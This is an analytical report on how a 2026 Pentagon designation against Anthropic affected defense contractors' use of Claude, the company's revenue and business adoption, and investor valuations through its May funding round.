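No one knows yet how much agencies will use Claude at these prices. The research firm Gartner has warned that costs under this kind of pricing are hard to predict, so an agency with a fixed budget may ration Claude. Anthropic also faces more competition than it did in February. In September, OpenAI signed a similar OneGov deal that runs to the end of 2028, and HHS plans to replace its temporary award with a competition in which several AI suppliers can win a place.

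## Palantir and other contractors under pressure to drop Claude

Defense contractors' decisions are a good test of Anthropic's March predictions. If Amodei was right that the designation covered only Pentagon contracts, companies that sell to the military would stop using Claude for that work but keep it for everything else. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, feared that many would drop it entirely.

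In February, before the ban, a defense official made "hazy threats" about barring subcontractors such as Palantir from using Claude, according to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*. Semafor warned that a formal designation "could scare even private sector customers away from Anthropic."

### How the designation reaches a contractor

When the designation became official, RTÉ reported that defense vendors would have to certify that they did not use Claude in their work with the Pentagon. The Pentagon relies on certification because it can't easily see which AI models its suppliers' engineers use. Companies take such statements seriously because the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid.

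Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, justified the designation by saying that Claude has "a different policy preference" built into it and that soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons or protection, Quartz reported. By this reasoning, a company that designs body armor with Claude's help is a risk even if no soldier uses the model. Michael's argument would be stronger with an example of a product that Claude had made worse. Armor makers also have to test their products, whatever software they use to design them.

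Contractors pass the obligation on to their subcontractors through contracts. The law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* explains that the Pentagon's procurement rules let it direct a contractor to exclude a particular supplier or refuse consent for a subcontract. The main contractor then needs assurance that its subcontractors have excluded the supplier too, since it can't honestly certify work it hasn't checked. A small parts maker may therefore first hear about the rule from a larger company and never discuss it with the Pentagon.

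Venable also thought the government might use an existing contract clause that enforces orders under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. An interagency council recommends these orders, which can exclude a supplier from new purchases or make agencies remove its products from their systems. Such an order could have affected companies that sell only to civilian agencies. The Pentagon instead relied on Section 4713 of the same law, which lets the head of one agency act without the council.

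A company has to find out where it uses Claude before it can certify anything. On 2 March, before Anthropic had received the formal letters, Mortlock and colleagues advised contractors to start with "government-facing products and services" and to have alternatives ready. A Claude subscription is easy to find in the accounts, but Claude is harder to find inside another supplier's software, in a cloud service that offers staff a choice of models, or in a programming tool that one engineer installed.

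The company then has to choose between keeping Claude out of its military work and dropping it altogether. It can separate the work with different accounts, rules for staff and checks on who uses what, but someone may still make a mistake. Suppose a company has a $50 million Pentagon contract and sees a 1% chance each year that an engineer will use Claude on it and cost the company the contract. The expected loss is:

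1% × $50 million = $500,000 a year

If the company's civilian engineers would lose less than that by switching to the next best model, it makes sense to drop Claude everywhere, even though the rules allow the company to keep it. Contractors had little hope of an exemption. *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, an analysis by the market research firm TBR, cites a Reuters report that the Pentagon would consider exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances."

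Contractors had also faced a companywide ban before. A 2018 law, often called the "Huawei ban," prohibits them from using certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. Venable compared Hegseth's post to that law but noted that Congress had explicitly authorized the Huawei ban, while no similar law clearly supported Hegseth's. A compliance officer who had replaced Huawei equipment throughout a company might still have found the post believable.

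### How Claude got into Palantir's military software

Palantir had more to lose than most contractors. According to TBR, it earned $2.4 billion from government contracts in 2025, or 53.7% of its revenue. Fortune (2026) described Palantir as the main channel through which the Pentagon used Claude.

The arrangement dates from November 2024, when Anthropic was working with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to bring Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies. Palantir already had software on classified networks, where a young AI company would have struggled to win approval on its own. In 2025 Anthropic also joined FedStart, a Palantir program that handles security approvals and continuous monitoring for other software companies and charges them by use. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune that "it's our stack that runs the LLMs."

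The best-known product in that stack is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from sources such as satellites and intelligence reports, picks out points of military interest and speeds up the planning of strikes. Claude helped analyze the data. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a television interview in which Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that preparing 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At 80 working hours per person, the old method took 4,000 hours of labor, a thousand times as much. Sankar was promoting his company's product and did not say how much of the saving came from Claude. He denied that AI picks the targets.

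Palantir was also involved in the events that led to the ban. Axios reported that the military used Claude through Palantir in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive then asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used. According to Fortune (2026), Michael later said that he had warned Hegseth about the Pentagon's dependence on a single software provider, and that this was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership."

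### What Palantir did in March

Karp's first public comments favored the Pentagon. At a conference on 3 March, he said the government could end up nationalizing the technology of AI companies that take away white-collar jobs and also "screw the military." He did not name Anthropic. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, saw a commercial worry behind the outburst, since Palantir might have to rebuild its products mid-contract for customers who pay for reliability.

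By 12 March, Karp was more careful. He told Fortune that Palantir was "legitimately still in the middle of all this" and that he didn't want to "bash people." He said on CNBC the same day that Palantir was still using Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) quoted him as saying, "Our products are integrated with Anthropic," though he expected to add other companies' models.

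Thirteen days after Hegseth's post, Palantir was openly ignoring it, and the Pentagon rewarded the company anyway. Later in March the department reportedly made Maven a "program of record," which gives the system long-term funding and makes it easier for the whole military to adopt. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) noted that Maven was still using Claude, which complicated the move.

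This is strong evidence that the Pentagon did not enforce Hegseth's post literally, but it may not have reassured smaller companies. The military needed Maven during a war with Iran, and Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. A contractor that the Pentagon could easily replace had no reason to expect the same leniency.

### Replacing Claude in Maven

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows that depended on Anthropic's technology. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) put the potential value of Palantir's Maven-related contracts at more than $1 billion.

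A prompt is a written instruction to the model, and engineers refine its wording until the model answers reliably. Another model may respond differently to the same words. For example, a workflow might have Claude read a field report, extract a vehicle's coordinates and pass them to a map. If the new model writes the coordinates in another format, the map may show the vehicle in the wrong place or not at all. Engineers would then have to find the problem, rewrite the prompt and test the whole sequence again. Installing a new model is quick, but making everything around it work takes longer, which helps explain why another source, close to Palantir, called swapping the models "simple" while Reuters' source expected rebuilding.

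The switch seems to have taken about four months. Karp said on 12 March that Claude was still in Palantir's products, and in early June the Pentagon was still testing possible replacements on classified systems. Vincent reported that Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago." If "months" means at least two, Palantir had finished by about 10 July.

Michael's account seems to conflict with the BBC's report that military work with Claude continued until early October. The work may have run on the roughly 10% of classified systems that had not yet switched in September, or Michael may have said too soon that Maven's switch was complete. On 11 October, Palantir's Sankar said that Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon.

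Sankar said the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that application developers choose which to use. TBR had expected OpenAI to become the default substitute for defense buyers, but the work went to several suppliers. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported in April that defense AI startups were suddenly getting calls from generals and wealthy investors.

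According to Sankar, the replacement had no operational impact. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and he did not say what it cost. Palantir doesn't appear to have published a figure, and it isn't clear whether the company or the Pentagon paid. A rough example shows how large the bill might have been. If 100 engineers worked on the switch for six months and each cost $400,000 a year, the total would be:

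100 × $400,000 × 0.5 = $20 million

Palantir could easily absorb the $20 million. Its revenue from the US government was $809 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone, up 90% from a year earlier, according to 鲍 in *Palantir电话会*, a report on the company's August earnings call. The $20 million would be about 2.5% of that revenue. Palantir also beat analysts' profit forecasts for the quarter, when it was probably doing much of the work of switching, and raised its annual revenue forecast by the largest amount in its history. The switch may have set back the engineers' other projects, but it did no visible damage to the company's results.

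### Palantir's commercial customers

Palantir kept working with Anthropic after removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems. In an interview published on 29 October, Sankar acknowledged that his company had been "stuck in the middle" but said he had no regrets. "We still work with Anthropic, we work with both frontier labs," he said (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). He also said that Palantir lets commercial customers choose their own models.

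Palantir therefore seems to have kept Claude for its commercial customers, although Sankar did not say how many of them use it. It had good reason to, because US companies paid Palantir $764 million in the second quarter, almost as much as the US government did, and their spending was growing faster.

The outcome was better for Anthropic than Hegseth had threatened in his post, but Palantir's customers can now leave Claude with much less trouble than the Pentagon had. Sankar said Palantir had worked hard since the dispute to let customers swap models safely, and he credited this flexibility with driving the company's commercial growth.

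### Contractors that dropped Claude

Lockheed Martin was the most prominent contractor to say it would look for other suppliers of language models. It expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work relied on a single supplier, O'Brien and Toropin reported in the week after the ban. Lockheed did not say how much it had been paying Anthropic, or whether it would also stop using Claude for civilian work. Its confidence was still bad news for Anthropic, because a customer that can switch models so easily has little reason to risk a military contract to keep one. Government contracting lawyers told Reuters that they expected companies like Lockheed to comply even though the ban might fail in court.

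Smaller companies moved just as quickly. Alexander Harstrick, a managing partner at J2 Ventures, which invests in defense startups, said ten of its companies had "backed off of their use of Claude for defense use cases" and were replacing it. He said most of them had large defense contracts and were therefore "very strict" in interpreting the requirements, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. The article also reported that some defense technology companies had told employees to stop using Claude.

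Harstrick didn't specify whether the ten startups kept Claude for other work. For a startup that sells only to the military, dropping Claude for defense work means dropping it for nearly everything. The ten probably weren't paying Anthropic very much, but they may be typical of hundreds of other small suppliers that reporters didn't ask.

### Contractors that separated military work

Microsoft took the position closest to Anthropic's. Its lawyers studied the designation and concluded that it "can continue to work with Anthropic on non-defense related projects." Microsoft had a reason to want this answer because it held a stake in Anthropic, but it could have lost large federal contracts if its lawyers were wrong. The government's lawyer later told Lin much the same about contractors' unrelated work.

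The same problem was more complicated for Amazon and Google, which do business with the Pentagon but also own shares in Anthropic and sell Claude to their cloud customers. Neither appears to have withdrawn Claude from commercial customers despite Hegseth's post.

Both companies could also sell the military alternatives to Claude. TBR noted that OpenAI had recently arranged to sell its models to defense agencies through Amazon's cloud service, for both classified and unclassified work. Google had its own Gemini models, which the Pentagon now uses in place of Claude. The designation cost Amazon and Google some military sales of Claude, but they could make up for it by selling competing models. As Anthropic shareholders, they still stood to lose if its other business suffered, so they had good reason to keep the restriction as narrow as the law allowed.

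Companies of this size can separate military from civilian work more easily. They already run separate cloud systems for government customers, with their own security controls, and can leave Claude out of the military ones. A company with 30 engineers who move between military and civilian projects every week would have to set up that separation from scratch.

### Contractors that changed nothing

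Contractors that kept using Claude as before are the hardest to identify because they had no reason to draw attention to themselves. Quartz wrote in March that some major contractors were still using it despite the blacklisting, but its example was Palantir, which eventually removed Claude from its Pentagon work.

Others may have had nothing to remove, because they already used Claude only for civilian work and could certify this without changing anything.

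### Caution beyond the law

The designation required contractors to stop using Claude on Pentagon contracts, so Anthropic was bound to lose some of their business. If a contractor spent $1 million a year on Claude, a fifth of it for Pentagon work, Anthropic would lose $200,000 under the law. Rao forecast that Anthropic would lose 50% to 100% of the revenue from such customers, or $500,000 to $1 million in this example. The additional $300,000 to $800,000 would be lost because the customer, out of caution, cut back more than the law required.

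Companies' public statements give less evidence of this extra loss than the headlines about "dropping" Claude suggest. Microsoft and Palantir kept working with Anthropic outside defense. J2's companies described giving up defense uses, which the designation would have required anyway. Their timing shows their caution more clearly, because they began replacing Claude within days even though the Pentagon gave contractors until September to remove it.

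Signs of wider caution come mostly from unnamed companies. Some appear in Anthropic's court filings, including a partner that switched to a rival model for its work at the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no connection to the Pentagon's designation. TBR warned that more contractors would be "derisking away from Claude" and that sales to companies close to the defense industry would suffer, but it gave no count of lost customers.

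The companies willing to explain their decisions were mainly large ones with in-house lawyers and several AI suppliers. Small subcontractors had more reason to give up Claude completely and less reason to announce it. The certifications cover only a company's work for the Pentagon, so they don't show how many kept Claude for civilian work. Anthropic could work this out from its billing records by comparing what each defense contractor paid before the ban and after Lin's injunction, but it has not published those figures.

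## Revenue and business customers after the ban

Anthropic's revenue grew faster in the weeks after the ban than in the weeks before it. Run-rate revenue was $14 billion on 12 February, passed $30 billion by 6 April and reached about $81 billion at the end of October. In March, chief financial officer Krishna Rao warned that the government's measures could cut 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. A loss of that size would be hard to see in totals that grew this quickly.

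### Run-rate and earned revenue

Until the fall, Anthropic mostly published run-rate figures, often in announcements about funding and partnerships. Willison (2026) listed several on his blog in May. To sell shares to the public, the company also had to report earned revenue, which is what it sold in each quarter under standard accounting rules. Its prospectus, filed on 26 October, covered the period through June. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

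| 2026 | Run-rate revenue (annual pace) | Earned revenue (actual sales) |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $14 billion on 12 February; about $19 billion in March | $4.7 billion |
| April to June | More than $30 billion on 6 April; more than $47 billion in May | $11.6 billion |
| July to September | More than $65 billion at the end of July; about $71 billion on 30 September | $17.0 billion |
| October | About $81 billion on 31 October | Not yet reported |

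Most of the run-rate figures are Anthropic's own. The July figure comes from a Bloomberg report cited in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and Ehsan (2026) calculated the September figure in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

Ehsan also explained that Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. A customer that spends an extra $1 million on a one-time project in October therefore adds $13 million to the run rate. Earned revenue, a steadier measure, was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Sacra (2026), a research firm that covers private companies.

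The run-rate figures are still useful for timing, because the first quarter's earned revenue combines two months before the ban with one month after it. Between the end of 2025, when the run rate was about $9 billion, and 12 February, it grew by roughly 36% every 30 days. Over the next 53 days, most of them after the ban, it grew faster:

($30 billion ÷ $14 billion)^(30 ÷ 53) ≈ 1.54, or about 54% every 30 days

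Growth slowed sharply in the summer, to about 4% a month in August and September, before a 14% jump in October. This timing suggests that the government's measures were not the main influence on sales. Growth was very fast in March, when all of the measures were in force, and the slow months came after Judge Rita Lin had suspended most of them. The October jump followed the D.C. Circuit's decision to uphold the remaining designation.

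But the growth in March is weak evidence about whether Anthropic lost big contracts. A bank that refused to sign a $10 million deal that month would have paid little of it in March, because the revenue would have arrived over the following year as its employees began using Claude. Most of the March growth must have come from customers who had already decided to buy.

### Businesses that pay through Ramp

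Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, has the best outside data on Anthropic's business customers. Its monthly index uses transactions from more than 85,000 American businesses, according to Ramp (2026). The index counts a business as an Anthropic customer in each month that it pays Anthropic any amount.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Change in percentage points | Growth on the previous month |
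|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | +2.8 | 17% |
| February | 24.4% | +4.9 | 25% |
| March | 30.6% | +6.3 | 25% |
| April | 34.4% | +3.8 | 12% |

In March, the month of the designation, Anthropic made its largest monthly gain since Ramp began keeping track. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, concluded in *What drives AI adoption?* that the government's threat had lost credibility because "businesses shrugged it off." Lin later attributed Anthropic's continued success to her injunction, but it took effect only on 2 April, so customers who signed up in March did so without its protection.

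The same data provide little evidence that the dispute brought in business customers. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reported that the previous record was in February, almost all of which came before the ban. January had also been one of the company's best months, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. The number of paying businesses grew by a quarter in each record month, with no clear change in the growth rate after the ban.

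In March, Kharazian observed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, was selling better than expected even though OpenAI's Codex was about as good and cheaper. He suggested that Anthropic had become "cool," partly through the contrast with OpenAI over the Pentagon. That contrast may have helped Anthropic later, but it can't explain the February figures he was discussing, which were nearly complete when it appeared.

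In April, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business adoption, with 34.4% of businesses to OpenAI's 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. A year earlier, Anthropic had been below 8% and OpenAI at about 32% (VentureBeat, 2026). Ramp has since revised its method (*How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, 2026), so later figures aren't strictly comparable. Under the new method, Anthropic was at 43.8% in September, three points ahead of OpenAI, and its monthly gains had slowed to a few tenths of a point.

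### Customers that Ramp misses

Ramp's data covers only companies that use its cards and bill payment service. Very large corporations usually have their own purchasing departments and negotiate directly with suppliers, so few are likely to be in the sample. The data may also miss companies that get Claude through an Amazon or Google cloud account if the bill doesn't list Claude separately. Ramp publishes figures for sectors such as manufacturing and finance, but not for defense contractors, the customers Rao was most worried about.

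The index also gives every business the same weight. The financial technology company that cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million would count as an Anthropic customer before and after the cut, so Ramp's adoption rate would not change at all. New small customers would take a long time to replace the money. Half of the businesses that pay for AI spend no more than $15.70 per employee per month on it, so a typical company with 50 employees spends:

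50 × $15.70 × 12 = $9,420 a year

Even if all of that went to Anthropic, the company would need about 530 such customers to replace the missing $5 million. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Kharazian wrote that the top 1% of businesses by spending per employee supply "the vast majority of enterprise revenues" for companies like Anthropic. His adoption figures are therefore good evidence against one of the fears from March, that ordinary companies with no military business would avoid Claude. They are much weaker evidence about the money at risk among big contractors and banks.

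Anthropic counted more than 500 customers spending at a rate of over $1 million a year in February and more than 1,000 by April, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hits $30 Billion Run Rate as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*. By the end of September, Rijo reported, Anthropic counted more than 1,900 customers that had each brought in over $1 million in the previous twelve months, including about 250 that had brought in over $10 million. The September count is stricter because it includes only customers that had already brought in the full amount.

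Large customers as a group didn't abandon Claude. However, the count of million-dollar customers doesn't show how many left, because new ones can offset the losses.

The prospectus contains another figure that seems to rule out serious losses. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%. Companies usually calculate this by taking the customers they had a year ago and dividing what those customers pay now by what they paid then. Suppose 100 customers each paid $1 million last year. Ten then quit over the blacklisting, and the other 90 raise their spending to $10 million each:

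(90 × $10 million) ÷ (100 × $1 million) = 900%

Revenue retention is still 900% even though one customer in ten has left. The measure is strong evidence that the remaining customers were spending much more, but it gives little evidence about whether any customers left.

### How a company can lose $2 billion and triple

Imagine a company that sold $5 billion last year and is on course to sell $17 billion this year. A government blacklisting then drives away $2 billion of business:

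$17 billion − $2 billion = $15 billion

$15 billion ÷ $5 billion = 3

A blacklisted company's sales could triple to $15 billion even if it would have sold more without the blacklisting. Newspapers might then report that the blacklisting had no effect. Accounts don't record lost sales, so the company's accounts would look the same as those of a company that was always going to sell $15 billion.

Anthropic's rapid growth makes lost revenue even harder to detect. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13.1 times what it had been a year earlier. Another $2 billion would have raised the multiple to 13.8, so a loss of that size would not be apparent from the growth figure alone.

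Estimating a loss this way requires knowing how quickly Anthropic would have grown without the ban. Its earlier growth of at least tenfold a year is one guide. Starting from $9 billion at the end of 2025, tenfold annual growth would have produced this run rate after ten months:

$9 billion × 10^(10 ÷ 12) ≈ $61 billion

The actual figure was $81 billion, about a third above the company's old trend, which is hard to reconcile with a crippling loss. But assuming elevenfold growth instead of tenfold would raise the projection by $5 billion, to about $66 billion, so the method can't detect or rule out a loss of $2 billion.

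The same growth has made the loss forecast in March less serious. At the February pace, $2 billion was about a seventh of a year's revenue, but at the October pace Anthropic takes in that much in nine days. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's, the company's 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, and a $2 billion loss would have reduced its potential sales by 4%. Anthropic could easily survive that, although $2 billion is still ten times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement that started the dispute.

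Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the federal ban and the designation, Business Standard reported. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Companies have a legal incentive to mention every plausible risk in a prospectus, so the warnings alone prove little.

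Anthropic's use of the word "may" suggests that by October it had not identified losses it considered material, since a company that describes a loss as possible when it has already happened can face shareholder lawsuits. However, a few hundred million dollars of lost contracts might not count as material for a business earning $17 billion a quarter.

### Coding, capacity and competition

Programmers were probably the biggest reason for the growth. Fortune (2026) linked Anthropic's rise from underdog status with a surge in professionals using its software for tasks such as coding. Programming assistants also produce more revenue per user than ordinary chatbots. When an engineer asks Claude to find a bug, the model may take dozens of steps to read files, run tests and rewrite code, and a business on a usage plan pays for all of them. This demand predates the dispute, since Anthropic upgraded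 Claude Code in November 2025.

For much of the spring, Anthropic could not serve all its customers. Kharazian reported in March that the company was "actively turning away revenue" because it lacked computing capacity, and in May that users had faced frequent outages and usage limits. A company in this position can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive computing power, according to an interview in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*.

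The shortage matters for the cost of the ban because a company that is already turning customers away may lose some at no immediate expense. Suppose Anthropic could serve $10 billion of demand and customers wanted $12 billion. If the blacklisting drove off $1.5 billion of that demand, the company would still sell everything it could produce:

$12 billion − $1.5 billion = $10.5 billion of demand, against $10 billion of capacity

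The customers who left would have made room for others who had been waiting, so if the blacklisting had driven off $3 billion in business, sales would have fallen by only $1 billion. In practice the replacement would be less exact, because a big contractor's steady use is worth more than that of many hobbyists at busy hours. But this may be why a bank's alarm in March had no visible effect on spring revenue.

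Any such protection should have faded as Anthropic added capacity. A deal with SpaceX relieved the shortage for a time. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, which it told investors costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic presumably paid extra because customers were waiting for the capacity. The spending helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to computing costs and to $2.0 billion of charges for a program that matches donations, so the loss does not show that the Pentagon's blacklisting hurt the company.

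The summer's slower growth also has explanations that don't involve the government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed a run of unpopular Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI and customers' concerns about how Anthropic retains data from its Fable model. He also mentioned claims that usage falls seasonally in the third quarter. Ramp found some support for this, since spending per employee at the heaviest-spending 1% of businesses fell 9.7% in August, when many engineers take vacations.

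Prices fell too. Kharazian calculated in September that businesses were paying an average of $0.68 per million tokens, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March. At the lower price, a customer has to use about 1.7 times as many tokens to produce the same revenue.

Customers also moved spending between suppliers quickly. Among businesses that track their AI usage through Ramp, Anthropic's share of spending on tokens rose from 51.3% in the week ending 25 September to 60.5% four weeks later, while OpenAI's fell by nine points. These businesses are a small and fairly technical sample, but the shift fits the October jump in Anthropic's run rate, and no change in the government's position explains the shift.

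### The export-control order in June

Federal export controls, rather than the ban or the designation, directly interrupted Anthropic's sales in June. To ensure it complied with the Commerce Department's controls, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer on 12 June. It restored them on 1 July.

The order had a different legal basis and stated reason from the blacklisting, so any sales it cost don't belong in an estimate of what the blacklisting cost. The two are harder to separate politically. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the order as a further attempt to punish Anthropic. When the models returned, Fortune (2026) noted a Politico report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. An estimate of what the whole quarrel with the administration cost would include any sales lost to the June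 order, but counting them as a cost of refusing the Pentagon's contract terms would require evidence that the refusal led to the order.

Anthropic hasn't published a figure for the sales it lost, but Ramp's data allow a rough guess. In the month after its return, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. If it had the same share of all revenue in June, and the run rate was then about $55 billion, the 19 days without it would have put this much at risk:

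$55 billion × (19 ÷ 365) × 11.4% ≈ $330 million

Anthropic probably kept most of that revenue, because customers who couldn't use Fable 5 could switch to an older Claude model. Ramp's sample also leans toward technical companies, so the true share was probably lower, although the estimate leaves out Mythos 5. Even so, $330 million is more than twice the annual revenue Anthropic expected to lose from Pentagon contracts. Losing one commercial model for three weeks may have reduced its 2026 sales as much as losing the Pentagon as a customer.

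Anthropic kept adding business customers during the withdrawal. Its share of businesses on Ramp rose 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Adoption may not show the withdrawal's full effect, since a business that loses access to one model but keeps paying for Claude still counts. The cloud analyst David Linthicum, asked about the danger to customers, told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk."

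### Records that could separate the causes

Anthropic could get much closer to an answer by comparing defense contractors with similar companies that don't sell to the military. Both groups had access to the same models, paid the same prices and suffered the same outages, so these causes would largely cancel out. Suppose the contractors were spending at a rate of $100 million a year in February and $180 million in June, while a matched group of civilian manufacturers went from $100 million to $240 million. The contractors' spending grew by 80%, yet the comparison suggests a loss:

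$240 million − $180 million = $60 million a year, or 25% of what they would have spent

The comparison would miss any fear that affected both groups equally. To measure that fear, Anthropic would need its sales records, particularly for deals that, before 27 February, its staff expected to close in the spring, along with the reasons customers gave for backing out. A log of requests it refused for lack of capacity would show whether other customers replaced those who left, and daily usage by model would show the effect of the June withdrawal.

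People outside Anthropic have fewer ways to measure how the ban affected its business customers. Okta, which manages employee logins, has anonymized records of the applications that people at more than 20,000 organizations use (Okta, 2026). If Okta separated defense contractors from its other customers, it could show whether the contractors stopped opening Claude in March, but not how much they had been paying.

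The customers described in Anthropic's court filings are hard to follow because Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, didn't name them. Anthropic does not appear to have said since then whether the financial institutions negotiating $180 million of deals signed, or whether the financial technology company restored the other half of its contract. The finance industry as a whole didn't turn away from Claude. In March, 52% of the finance companies in Ramp's data were paying Anthropic and 46% were paying OpenAI. The 52% counts companies that pay Anthropic any amount, so it could include any of Smith's customers, even the one that had just cut its spending by $5 million.

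## Investors, valuation and the stock market listing

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion two weeks before the ban, at $965 billion three months after it, and at about $1.5 trillion when the company went public in November. Those who bought in May or November knew about the dispute with the Pentagon, so the blacklisting did not stop Anthropic from raising money. It may still have lowered the share price, and investors disagreed about how serious the danger was.

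### The February valuation

A private company has no daily share price. Its valuation is the price investors agree to pay for new shares in a funding round, multiplied by the total number of shares. Anthropic announced on 12 February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. One of the investors, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, called Anthropic "the clear category leader in enterprise AI." This valuation is the best baseline for judging the ban's effect because investors agreed on it before the government acted against the company.

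1789 Capital, a venture capital firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, had reportedly decided in February not to invest in Anthropic for ideological reasons. The firm's close ties to the president make it an atypical investor, and Anthropic raised the $30 billion without it.

### What investors said in March

On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letters, Reuters reported that some investors were racing to contain the damage. They feared that a long dispute "could devastate the company's business," according to seven people familiar with the matter. Amodei had discussed the problem with Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were in touch with Anthropic's executives, and some investors were contacting people they knew in the Trump administration.

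Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) described a letter of concern from the Information Technology Industry Council. The trade group's members include Anthropic's rival OpenAI, as well as Amazon and Nvidia, which both own shares in Anthropic.

Reuters reported that the investors mainly wanted to prevent a ban on Claude at every Pentagon contractor. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, described the same danger to the court five days later. The investors' alarm somewhat supports his account, since they were not trying to win a lawsuit. However, they had been talking to Anthropic's executives, so they may have been repeating the company's view of the risk.

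The largest backers said little in public. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic had come up at a recent meeting between Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side, according to Mathews (2026) in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which was the biggest user of Amazon's custom chips. But Amazon also sold cloud services to the Pentagon, and an open quarrel with Hegseth could have put that business at risk. Amazon's silence is therefore weak evidence that it thought the blacklisting harmless or agreed with the Pentagon.

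Mathews spoke to six investors, whose opinions ranged widely:

- J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds didn't expect "any real negative impact" because the Pentagon agreement was "really just one contract." He was nevertheless disappointed that the two sides were arguing about national security in public.
- Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he "did not agree" with Anthropic's position.
- Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital had published an essay praising Amodei as a champion of ethics in AI.
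- Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to be a "net positive" for the company. He thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it turned out to be a net negative.

Six people are a small sample of the roughly 270 investors Anthropic had besides its largest ones. Their disagreement was partly about ethics, so it is weak evidence of what they thought the shares were worth. One had recently sold, but Mathews did not report the price or the reason. The Wedbush analyst Dan Ives was already predicting that businesses would pause Claude projects.

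Russell was right that the contract was small, but an investor could accept that and still worry about the blacklisting. Suppose an investor thought there was a 10% chance that the government would enforce Hegseth's post, and that this would halve Anthropic's value. The expected loss would be:

10% × 50% × $380 billion = $19 billion

This is 95 times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. But it is only 5% of the company's value, and investors' valuations of a fast-growing company can easily change by more than that in a month for other reasons. Anthropic also had no public share price in March, so outsiders could not see whether buyers were demanding a discount.

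Anthropic's plans suggest it still expected to find buyers for its shares. Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) reported that the company was considering an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, and had held early talks with Wall Street banks. The story appeared on the evening of 26 March, US time, the day Judge Rita Lin blocked most of the government's measures. The talks had almost certainly begun earlier, while those measures were still in force. But talking to banks commits a company to very little, and Anthropic could have dropped the plan if Lin had ruled against it.

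### The $965 billion round in May

On 28 May, Anthropic announced that it had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. That figure includes the new money, so the existing business was worth $900 billion to the investors. Compared with February, its value had risen to:

($965 billion − $65 billion) ÷ $380 billion ≈ 2.4 times

Iconiq helped lead the round and Lightspeed joined it, although in March both had been looking for a way to contain the dispute. GIC, which had invested in February, also helped lead it. These firms had seen more of the company's finances than the public had, and they probably would not have paid more than twice February's price if they had found a large loss of customers.

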